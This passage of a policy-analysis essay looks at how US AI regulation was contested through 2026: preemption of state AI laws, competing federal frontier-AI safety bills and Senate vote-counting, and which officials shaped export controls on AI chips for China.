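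By the end of November, neither proposal had become law. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan was now calling for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### One standard or fifty

Trump's order argues for a single standard on the grounds that 50 sets of rules make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups, and that American companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win a race with foreign adversaries. It also argues that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. Trahan's office argued more modestly that standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers "belong and can be better implemented at the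 federal level".

Defenders of state authority reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Carson describes state lawmakers as a "backstop" who protected families from technology companies while Congress stalled. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell pointed to state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Few of these people oppose a federal law itself. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to pass a comprehensive one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

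The argument about borders is a good one for rules on how companies build models. A company usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a strict rule in one large state can bind customers and companies in the other 49, whose voters had no say in it. The argument is much weaker for rules on how models are used, because an employer in Colorado can follow Colorado's hiring rules without affecting anyone in Texas. The Great American AI Act sensibly distinguished between these two kinds of rules.

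The argument about start-ups is less convincing for safety laws. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of large advanced models, which few start-ups can afford to build. Illinois also based much of its law on the other two. Companies don't currently face 50 conflicting safety laws, though they might one day.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what Congress would put in place of the state laws. Someone worried about catastrophic risk could reasonably trade three state laws for mandatory audits of every leading company but refuse to trade them for a children's safety bill. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would avoid that choice but sacrifice most of the uniformity that the companies want.

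### Who was pivotal

| Attempt | Who pushed it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Cruz | Blackburn and a few other Republican senators |
| Defence bill, 2025 | House Republican leaders | Negotiators of the final text |
| Executive order, 2025 | Trump | Judges, on the lawsuits |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | Senate Democrats |
| White House trade, 2026 | The White House and Blackburn | Senate Democrats |

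Blackburn has the best claim to have changed an outcome. Her backing might have got the five-year ban passed, and Andrews confirms in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the compromise had momentum until she withdrew her support. But Cruz had an obvious motive to blame one colleague, and Blackburn could not have removed the ban alone. Republicans held 53 seats, so even with every Democrat on her side she needed three other Republicans. Another senator from Tennessee would have faced the same pressure from musicians and might have made the same choice.

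Trump could sign the order without anyone's agreement, but he needed judges to make it effective against a state that refused to back down. Judge Frank's personal influence was probably small, since another judge could well have rejected such a late request.

The two proposals of 2026 would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from Democrats. Trahan's support mattered mainly as a sign that Democrats might provide those votes, but the reaction of her House colleagues suggested that they wouldn't. From January, Democrats will decide which preemption bills reach a Senate vote, but passing one will still take some Republican votes and Trump's signature. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control but thinks a federal standard is possible. Without a deal, state laws remain in force, which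 gives their defenders a lasting advantage.

### Would a positional model have predicted 99 to 1?

Suppose each senator has an ideal length for the ban, from zero to ten years, and votes for whichever option is closer to it. A senator who wants more than two and a half years prefers Cruz and Blackburn's five-year compromise to no ban. A senator who wants less than five prefers no ban to a ten-year one. A senator who wants between two and a half and five years would therefore vote for the compromise on Monday and against the ten-year ban on Tuesday without any change of mind.

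The model can therefore explain how the ten-year ban could fail even if the compromise was close to passing. An analyst who knew that Blackburn and Collins had joined the Democrats and that other Republicans were uneasy could have predicted a narrow majority for removing the ban.

Sincere voting is an unlikely explanation for the margin. If all 99 senators had voted sincerely, each must have wanted a ban shorter than five years, including Cruz, who had spent weeks promoting a ten-year ban. Some randomness in the votes wouldn't explain the margin either. If 55 senators wanted the ban removed and each of the other 45 had an independent one-in-five chance of joining them, the expected result would be 64–36.

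Senators' votes depended partly on how they expected others to vote. After Blackburn withdrew her support, supporters of the ban expected to lose, and voting to keep it would have put them on record against their own governors and state child safety laws for no gain. Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, citing The Hill. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that removing the ban also made it easier for some conservatives to support the budget bill. Most Republicans cared far more about that bill than about AI. Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the ban, had just announced his retirement and did not have to worry about re-election.

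A bargaining model would probably have done worse. One side asked for ten years and the other for none, so a weighted average of their positions would have been about five, the compromise that failed. A forecaster could not have predicted from the senators' positions on Monday morning that Blackburn would reject the wording by the evening.

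## Federal safety bills for frontier AI in 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed binding safety rules for frontier AI, although members of both parties had written several bills. Two events on 29 September, one at the White House and one on the Senate floor, largely explain why.

### The Joint Commitment

Pressure for a law had been growing all summer. On 16 September, Brad Carson's group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allies including Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders. They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers. They wanted the government rather than companies to set binding standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further.

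Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the companies' executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, voluntary standards that he called "morally binding".

The one-page document's premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). A company that skips an audit would not be breaking a law by doing so, although the Federal Trade Commission might conceivably treat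 the broken public promise as deception.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the commitment and called it only "a start". David Sacks, who still advised Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text, which Trump also signed, is consistent with both readings and contains the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, attended the meeting and told reporters afterwards that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to any legislation. Two weeks earlier he had said that the companies "can self-police". Johnson's leadership team decided which bills reached the House floor, so a safety bill had poor prospects there whatever the Senate did.

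### Warner's request

The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill immediately. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls.

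Developers of frontier models would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and put a safety plan in place. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner told the Senate that the September bill was "as pared down as possible", but it more than doubled the pre-release access period in his July bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, and gave the access to a civilian board instead of the National Security Agency. The July bill would have given the agency access 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

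Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill immediately, without a recorded vote, unless any senator objects. An objector doesn't have to give a reason. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected.

Unlike a vote, the failed request for unanimous consent didn't require other senators to take a position, so it adds nothing to the voting records that analysts use to estimate senators' ideal points. The bill also survived, so Warner could make the same request again the next day, or a committee could take up the bill in the ordinary way.

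He probably did not expect to succeed, because the bill did not yet have a number and the Senate was about to leave Washington until after the election. But his request made a Republican publicly object to an AI safety bill five weeks before the election.

Cruz's objection probably made almost no difference to the bill's fate, although newspapers reported that he had blocked it. Party leaders normally keep someone on the floor to object on their colleagues' behalf. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was backing a different bill, and his deputy, John Barrasso, had said he saw no proposal close to ready for a vote. An ordinary vote would have required 60 senators to end debate, and the Democrats had 47. Even if the bill had passed the Senate, Johnson could have stopped it in the House, and Trump could have vetoed it.

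Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. That may well be true, but the members he had met could all still reject his bill.

### What Cruz wanted instead

Cruz objected that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

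The complaint about authority has some merit. The July bill (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. If the September bill kept that definition, the new board would have had wide discretion in deciding which models met it, and therefore whom to regulate. The complaint about haste is weaker coming from Cruz, because he chaired the committee that could have held hearings.

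Cruz was also negotiating his own catastrophic-risk bill with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft from Senate negotiators would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm), given the government power to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. This was probably the text Cruz was working on. If so, he and Warner disagreed less about whether anyone should be able to stop a model than about who would decide and what would happen to state law.

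Those talks were going badly. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year but found the negotiators at odds over how far it should go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both said they were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

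He may have been sincere, but the talks also allowed Republicans to reject Warner's bill without appearing to oppose safety legislation, and the public record does not show which mattered more to him. Even a deal with Klobuchar might not have won over the other Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, was not part of the negotiations and opposed preempting state laws in return for a weak federal standard.

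Josh Hawley was the clearest Republican exception. In a newspaper article that same Tuesday, he cited national security in calling for mandatory testing of models before their release. He had already introduced a bill on the subject with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a compulsory testing programme and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

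The Senate sent Hawley's bill to Cruz's committee on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before Warner's request. Legisletter lists no later action. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by mid-September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were appealing directly to congressional leaders for a vote.

### Why jurisdiction matters

Each committee handles bills on a set list of subjects, called its jurisdiction. In the Senate, the presiding officer normally refers a new bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, on the advice of a nonpartisan official called the parliamentarian. The bill's prospects then depend largely on that committee's chair. Hawley's bill was about testing by the Energy Department, but it went to the Commerce Committee, so Cruz, the chair, could stop it by not acting on it.

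Frontier AI has no obvious home, and the sponsors of the main bills have given the job to different parts of the government:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would get the job |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Energy Department |
| Secure A.I. Development Act, July 2026 | Warner | National Security Agency and a new risk board |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu, Moran | Department of Homeland Security |
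| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Commerce Department |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act, September 2026 | Warner | A new board in the Commerce Department |

The choice of department affects who considers the bill now, who will oversee the work later, and how much the public will see. Lori Trahan defended putting AI safety in Commerce, saying it would be "out in the open", not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Someone mainly worried about stolen models or AI-designed weapons might prefer the agencies that already handle secrets.

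Because many committees have some claim to jurisdiction over frontier AI, a bill's sponsor can try several of them. But this also means that multiple chairs can each demand a say, and none is clearly to blame if nothing passes.

### The election and the new chairs

On 3 November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers. They gained nine Senate seats, which would take them from 47 to 56, against 44 for the Republicans. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote slightly more cautiously in a letter of 19 November that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats". John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had just won re-election, mentioned victories in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where the party had not won a Senate race for decades.

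AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for the post and made AI regulation a key part of his campaign, according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026). *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he promised to move bipartisan bills that would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create.

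Schumer seems to have remained leader, since the title of Mesa's article on the filibuster refers to his "victory". The outcome probably makes only a modest difference for AI, because either man would have led the same 56 senators and Hickenlooper had asked both for a "day-one plan" on AI.

The change of committee chairs matters more. By custom, the most senior member of the new majority on each committee becomes chair. That would return Commerce to Cantwell, who chaired it until January 2025, and give Intelligence to Warner. In October, Cantwell published six principles for governing frontier AI in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*. She has called for strong federal standards with independent testing. From January, she could schedule a markup of Warner's or Hawley's bill without Cruz's agreement.

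The election therefore weakened Cruz's bargaining position. December is his last chance to write a safety bill as chair, and Democrats have little reason to accept terms they could improve on in January.

### New proposals from the House

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the House bills. Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It sets duties that increase with the size of the developer, including publishing information about each model, managing catastrophic risk, undergoing independent audits and reporting incidents.

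The original bill would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan said in September that it should "just be the start", and by late November she had moved to floor preemption. With her party about to control the House, she depends less on Obernolte to get a bill to a House vote. But she still needs Republican votes in the Senate, and giving up the preemption that Republicans wanted could make those votes harder to win.

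On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and outside checks on the companies' work. The government would also get emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, a power that the Joint Commitment does not give anyone.

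Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy welcomed the room it leaves for Utah to set its own safeguards. Maloy's support is useful but limited evidence that not all Republicans require preemption in return for a federal law. She is one House member, and her support doesn't show that a bloc of senators would agree. The sponsors also have yet to publish the bill's text, and many disputes, such as exactly when the government could stop a model, arise only once a bill has specific wording.

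### A new committee for AI?

Hickenlooper's letter also proposed a Select Committee on AI, a special panel set up for a single subject. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a bipartisan one in late September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Van Hollen replied to Hickenlooper by proposing a joint committee and stronger oversight by the existing committees instead. As of 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating the best way to act quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026).

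Leaders of existing committees have reason to object. Cantwell, for instance, could lose control of AI bills soon after regaining it. Hickenlooper seems to have anticipated such objections, since he wrote that the new panel could "complement the work of our other relevant committees".

How much power the existing chairs would lose depends on the resolution that creates the panel. Some select committees, including the one on intelligence, can consider bills and send them to the full Senate, while others can only investigate and publish reports. A select committee with legislative authority would take power from the chairs and give some of it to the party leaders, who usually choose the members. Joint committees usually have no power over bills, so Van Hollen's would probably leave the chairs' control over legislation intact.

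A single committee could hire specialist staff and could not blame other committees for inaction. But it would take months to set up, and the new Congress lasts only two years. If it shared jurisdiction with the Commerce Committee, it would also add another chair whose cooperation a bill might need. A panel that investigates incidents and leaves bills to Cantwell looks like the better choice for anyone who wants a law soon.

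Hickenlooper also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing the work. He wants to regulate frontier models the way nuclear weapons and aircraft are regulated, according to Gioino (2026) in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*. These proposals would need far more Republican support than a select committee would.

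### Counting votes for 2027

With 56 Senate seats, the Democrats need four Republicans to end debate on a safety bill and 11, a quarter of Republican senators, to override a veto. An override also takes two-thirds of the House, or 290 members if everyone votes. Even a majority as large as the 257 seats the Democrats won in 2008 would leave them 33 votes short.

These figures assume that every Democrat votes for the bill. The new senators from Kansas, Mississippi and Texas may be more cautious about regulation than Warner, and the bill needs another Republican vote for each one who defects.

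Trump is the pivotal actor for a stand-alone bill. He opposes binding rules, and no one has identified close to 11 Republican senators who would vote to override his veto of an AI bill. Four Republicans matter only for a bill he would sign, and his approval would probably win over far more than four. In the pivotal politics model, the election therefore changed who proposes bills much more than which bills can become law.

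In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns. Such a law might build on the Joint Commitment by making the promised audits compulsory, and Trump could present his signature as codifying his own agreement. He and Cruz would probably want preemption in return, so Cantwell and the Democrats' Senate leader would largely decide whether their party accepted the deal.

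Whether Democrats should take that deal depends partly on how soon they expect dangerous models. Since a modest law can block a stricter one later, Democrats who hope to win the presidency in 2028 have a reason to wait. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is likely before then should accept weaker rules now. Hickenlooper raised both considerations in his letter, warning of short-term catastrophic risk and calling the next two years an "audition" for the presidential election. A bill that Trump vetoes would help Democrats make their case to voters but would not reduce the short-term risk.

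Sponsors could also attach a testing requirement to the defence bill, the route that supporters of chip controls have taken. The people who negotiate that bill's final text would then matter more than Trump.

Trump would turn out not to be pivotal if a compulsory testing bill died even after he announced that he would sign it. The obstacle would be Republican senators if the bill fell short of 60 votes, or Cantwell if it never left committee. He would also turn out not to be pivotal if Congress overrode his veto. The most likely cause of an override would be a serious AI accident, which could change many Republicans' positions at once. Brian Schatz, a cosponsor of Warner's bill, said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if a catastrophic event occurred before the election.

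Cosponsorship will provide earlier evidence than any vote of whether the Senate could override a Trump veto. Hawley already supports mandatory testing, so an override would require ten more Republican senators, who would probably have to start cosponsoring bills well before one reached Trump.

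## Who controls the export of AI chips

Unlike a binding AI safety law, a change in which AI chips American companies may sell to China does not have to pass Congress. Between October 2022 and November 2026, officials used one statute to restrict those sales, loosen the restrictions and then tighten some of them again.

### How an export rule is made

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the president to control exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and the Commerce Secretary does this through BIS. Congress left nearly everything else open, including which chips to control and how strictly. It also exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and from most court review, so judges rarely matter here, though they mattered a good deal in the fight over state AI laws.

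BIS staff normally draft a rule and work out its technical thresholds. The departments of State, Defense and Energy comment on the draft, and the White House's regulatory office reviews it before publication. The National Security Council (NSC) can settle disagreements between departments, or start the process by asking for a rule. BIS often publishes the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before BIS collects public comments.

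BIS can act even faster by letter. In August 2022 it told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that the company needed a licence to sell two of its best chips to China. The public rule followed six weeks later.

Most rules require a licence instead of banning sales, so exports depend largely on how BIS treats applications. BIS refuses applications under a "presumption of denial" unless the applicant makes an unusually good case, while applicants have a real chance under case-by-case review. A president who wants to open a market can therefore change the standard for granting licences without changing the list of controlled chips.

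BIS sends licence applications to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to respond. If the departments disagree, a committee chair from Commerce decides, but a department that objects can appeal to higher committees and finally to the president. Under a 1995 executive order, the process should take no more than 90 days, not counting certain pauses.

BIS also investigates violations, and the Justice Department prosecutes the criminal ones. Officials can add companies they consider a security risk to the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send those companies American technology, and often do not get one.

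### The controls under Biden

The rule of 7 October 2022 required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department published it, but the idea probably came from the White House. Dean Ball told Statecraft that White House staff had very heavily influenced Biden's chip controls. His evidence is second-hand because he joined the government in 2025 and was repeating public accounts and what others had told him.

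The public record supports him, though. Three weeks before the rule came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Tarun Chhabra led technology work on Sullivan's staff.

BIS still had to turn that aim into technical limits. The rule covered only chips that were both powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a legal version with slower connections. BIS took a year to close the gap, and Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

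In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes it as a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. A rule this broad, issued so late, must have had the president's approval, but there is little public evidence of who pushed for it.

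### The reversals under Trump

The diffusion rule never took full effect. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The decision seems to have come from above BIS. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reports that the White House said soon after Trump's return that it would undo Biden's controls. BIS did not formally rescind the rule for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster points out that companies spent that time unsure which parts still applied.

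Policy on China changed direction twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped the sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. Trump told reporters in August that he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% of the revenue from these sales and had settled for 15%. Nobody else in the government could have made that bargain, though a president has reasons to present himself as the dealmaker. The bargain was hard to reconcile with the 2018 Act, which forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application.

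The next change is the clearest case of a presidential decision. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. BIS published the necessary rule in January 2026, setting the conditions for sales and replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that by 11 May 2026 BIS had licensed the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

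Nvidia held licences to export H200s to China, but it described its shipments as limited and had stopped them altogether by mid-November.

### "Commerce has the pen"

By then a different route was getting more attention, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries and so use advanced chips that they could not legally import. One such data centre company was Singapore-based Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. BIS began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and later passed the case to the Justice Department. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of such exports.

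Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*, by Catalini and Rugaber, cites a New York Times report that US intelligence suspects she is a Chinese spy. China denies the spying allegations. Trump defended Huang by repeating Huang's statement that he had no idea she was a spy.

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Bessent said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US trade representative had all wanted Megaspeed listed for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Ball had used the same phrase to describe his own power over the AI Action Plan.

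Commerce should have less control over Entity List additions than Bessent implied. Under BIS's regulations, an interagency committee adds companies to the list by majority vote. Commerce chairs it, State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury takes part where appropriate. If Bessent's account is right, three of the five possible votes were in favour, enough to outvote Commerce. Commerce may never have called a vote, which would make it an agenda setter in the strict sense. Or the other departments may have complained without forcing a decision, because a listing could have upset a fragile trade truce with China.

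Bessent was also hardly a neutral witness. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) had reported two days earlier that he confronted Lutnick about the matter, which Commerce denied. But the Times separately reported that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales.

An official's account of the president's wishes is weak evidence of those wishes when it is given during a quarrel with a colleague. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, quote Bessent as saying that Trump had made it "very clear" China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. But Trump himself had announced the sale of the H200, which is above the H100. A week after making the claim, Bessent told CNBC that no further restrictions on older chips were needed.

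### The remote-access rule

In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access, effective on the 19th. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC, although the legal authority belonged to Commerce. Agencies almost never announce that someone else wrote their rules, and this statement is the best evidence of authorship for any of these decisions. Commerce may have wanted to avoid blame for a rule that the chip industry would dislike, or the White House may have wanted everyone to know that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had lost.

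*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. But The Information had reported by late August that a small group in the administration was already working on a rule. The scandal therefore probably affected when the rule came out and who got to finish it more than whether anyone wanted it. This is close to what Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts, in which a proposal is ready before the crisis that gives it a chance.

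The rule applies to chips going to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score on this measure is, roughly, its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 or H200 that is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them:

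12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

Companies train leading models on many thousands of chips, so the threshold is low enough to catch any serious attempt to train one. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which prevents an operator from staying under the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

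BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American buyers. These requirements resemble a small part of the diffusion rule, most of which the same document formally repealed. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the change in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

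The rule came out on the day Trump left to meet Xi Jinping (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Trump could have delayed it until after the trip, so he presumably accepted it, but no public evidence shows that he asked for it.

The rule still gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026). Treasury officials who wanted a strict policy wrote the text, but Lutnick, who reportedly resisted one, will apply it for as long as he keeps his job. This is a clear example of the principal-agent problem. Whether the rule stops Chinese companies will depend on thousands of licensing decisions that get much less attention than the rule did.

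### Huang's access to Trump

Perhaps none of these officials mattered much and policy followed Nvidia's interests. Huang had far better access to the president than most of the people who worked on export controls. He met Trump shortly before the H20 reversal in July 2025, and again on 3 December 2025, five days before the H200 announcement. According to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), he visited the White House on 29 September 2026 to discuss AI safety, and Trump gave him the National Medal of Science on 8 October. The new rule came within days of his resignation.

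The timing suggests influence but doesn't establish it, because a person who sees the president often will have seen him shortly before almost any decision. Huang also lost some important arguments. He dined at Trump's Florida club in early April 2025, and the government restricted the H20 within days. Nvidia never got permission to sell China its best chips, known as Blackwell. The group drafting the remote-access rule was at work while Huang was still in favour.

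Trump also had his own reasons to allow sales. He was negotiating with China over trade and wanted a share of the revenue. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, argued that Chinese companies would otherwise turn to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. Huang's access to Trump probably helped most when he offered a deal that Trump already found attractive. It may also have delayed the rule on remote access, which would explain why a draft from August appeared only in November. A person familiar with BIS's investigation of Megaspeed denied that Nvidia had intervened.

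A better test will come when Huang's successor runs Nvidia. If Trump lets Nvidia sell China stronger chips even though he isn't close to the new chief executive, his relationship with Huang was probably not the main cause.

### One statute, opposite policies

The table gives the most likely decision-maker at each step.

| Date | Decision | Who probably decided | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrict advanced chips for China | White House staff | Ball's second-hand account and Sullivan's speech |
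| January 2025 | License chips worldwide | Biden's White House and BIS | Mostly inference |
| May 2025 | Stop enforcing the worldwide rule | Trump's White House | Its earlier promise to undo Biden's controls |
| July–August 2025 | Allow H20 sales | Trump | His own account of the bargain |
| December 2025 | Allow H200 sales | Trump | He announced it before BIS wrote the rule |
| 2026, until November | Keep Megaspeed off the Entity List | Lutnick | Accusations from a rival |
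| November 2026 | Restrict remote access | Treasury and NSC staff | BIS's own press release |

Neither the 2018 Act nor BIS's legal authority changed during these four years, yet at different times the bureau refused to license advanced chips for China, approved nearly 900,000 of them, and published a rule that other departments had written. A voting-power index could not explain these differences because there are no votes to count.

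Chinese models improved, and by 2025 Beijing could retaliate with its own export controls, so a second Biden administration might also have made some concessions. But it would hardly have abandoned its own diffusion rule within four months or asked Nvidia for a share of its revenue. The president's counterfactual influence over these two decisions was therefore very large.

The influence of officials below the president depended on how closely he was paying attention. Ball said that Trump's White House generally treated a Commerce rule as Commerce's business, which gave Lutnick a lot of freedom to decide policy. Lutnick lost much of that freedom in a week, after a scandal made chip exports a problem for Trump himself. BIS's career officials rarely appear in the public record. They surely shaped thresholds and licence conditions, but no account shows them deciding the direction of policy.

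### Can BIS enforce its rules?

BIS is small for the work it does. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency funding that Congress had given BIS, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Democratic senators put this at 10.5% of BIS's budget, which implies a total of about $190 million. Megaspeed alone reportedly bought about 20 times that amount in products from Nvidia. BIS had fewer than 600 employees around that time, and they cover more than chips.

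The cut also shows how an official could weaken export controls without rewriting a rule, by leaving the agency too few people to enforce it. The senators who objected included Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Appropriations Committee. She and her Democratic counterpart, Patty Murray, disputed the budget office's authority to accept only part of the emergency money.

Delays are more ambiguous evidence of a staff shortage. Nvidia said reviewing and licensing its H200 sales took more than half a year, at least twice the 90-day limit. But the House committee's figures cover only 21 applications, which is not a heavy load even for a small agency. Disagreement about the sales or close scrutiny of the buyers is a more likely cause of the delay than a lack of staff.

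A shortage of staff also doesn't explain the Megaspeed case very well. Investigating a foreign data centre takes people and time, but listing a company that several departments already want to list takes little of either. The new rule will be a harder test of BIS's capacity, because its officials will have to find out who is using chips in data centres around the world and who the customers' parent companies are.

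### Congress tries to take some control back

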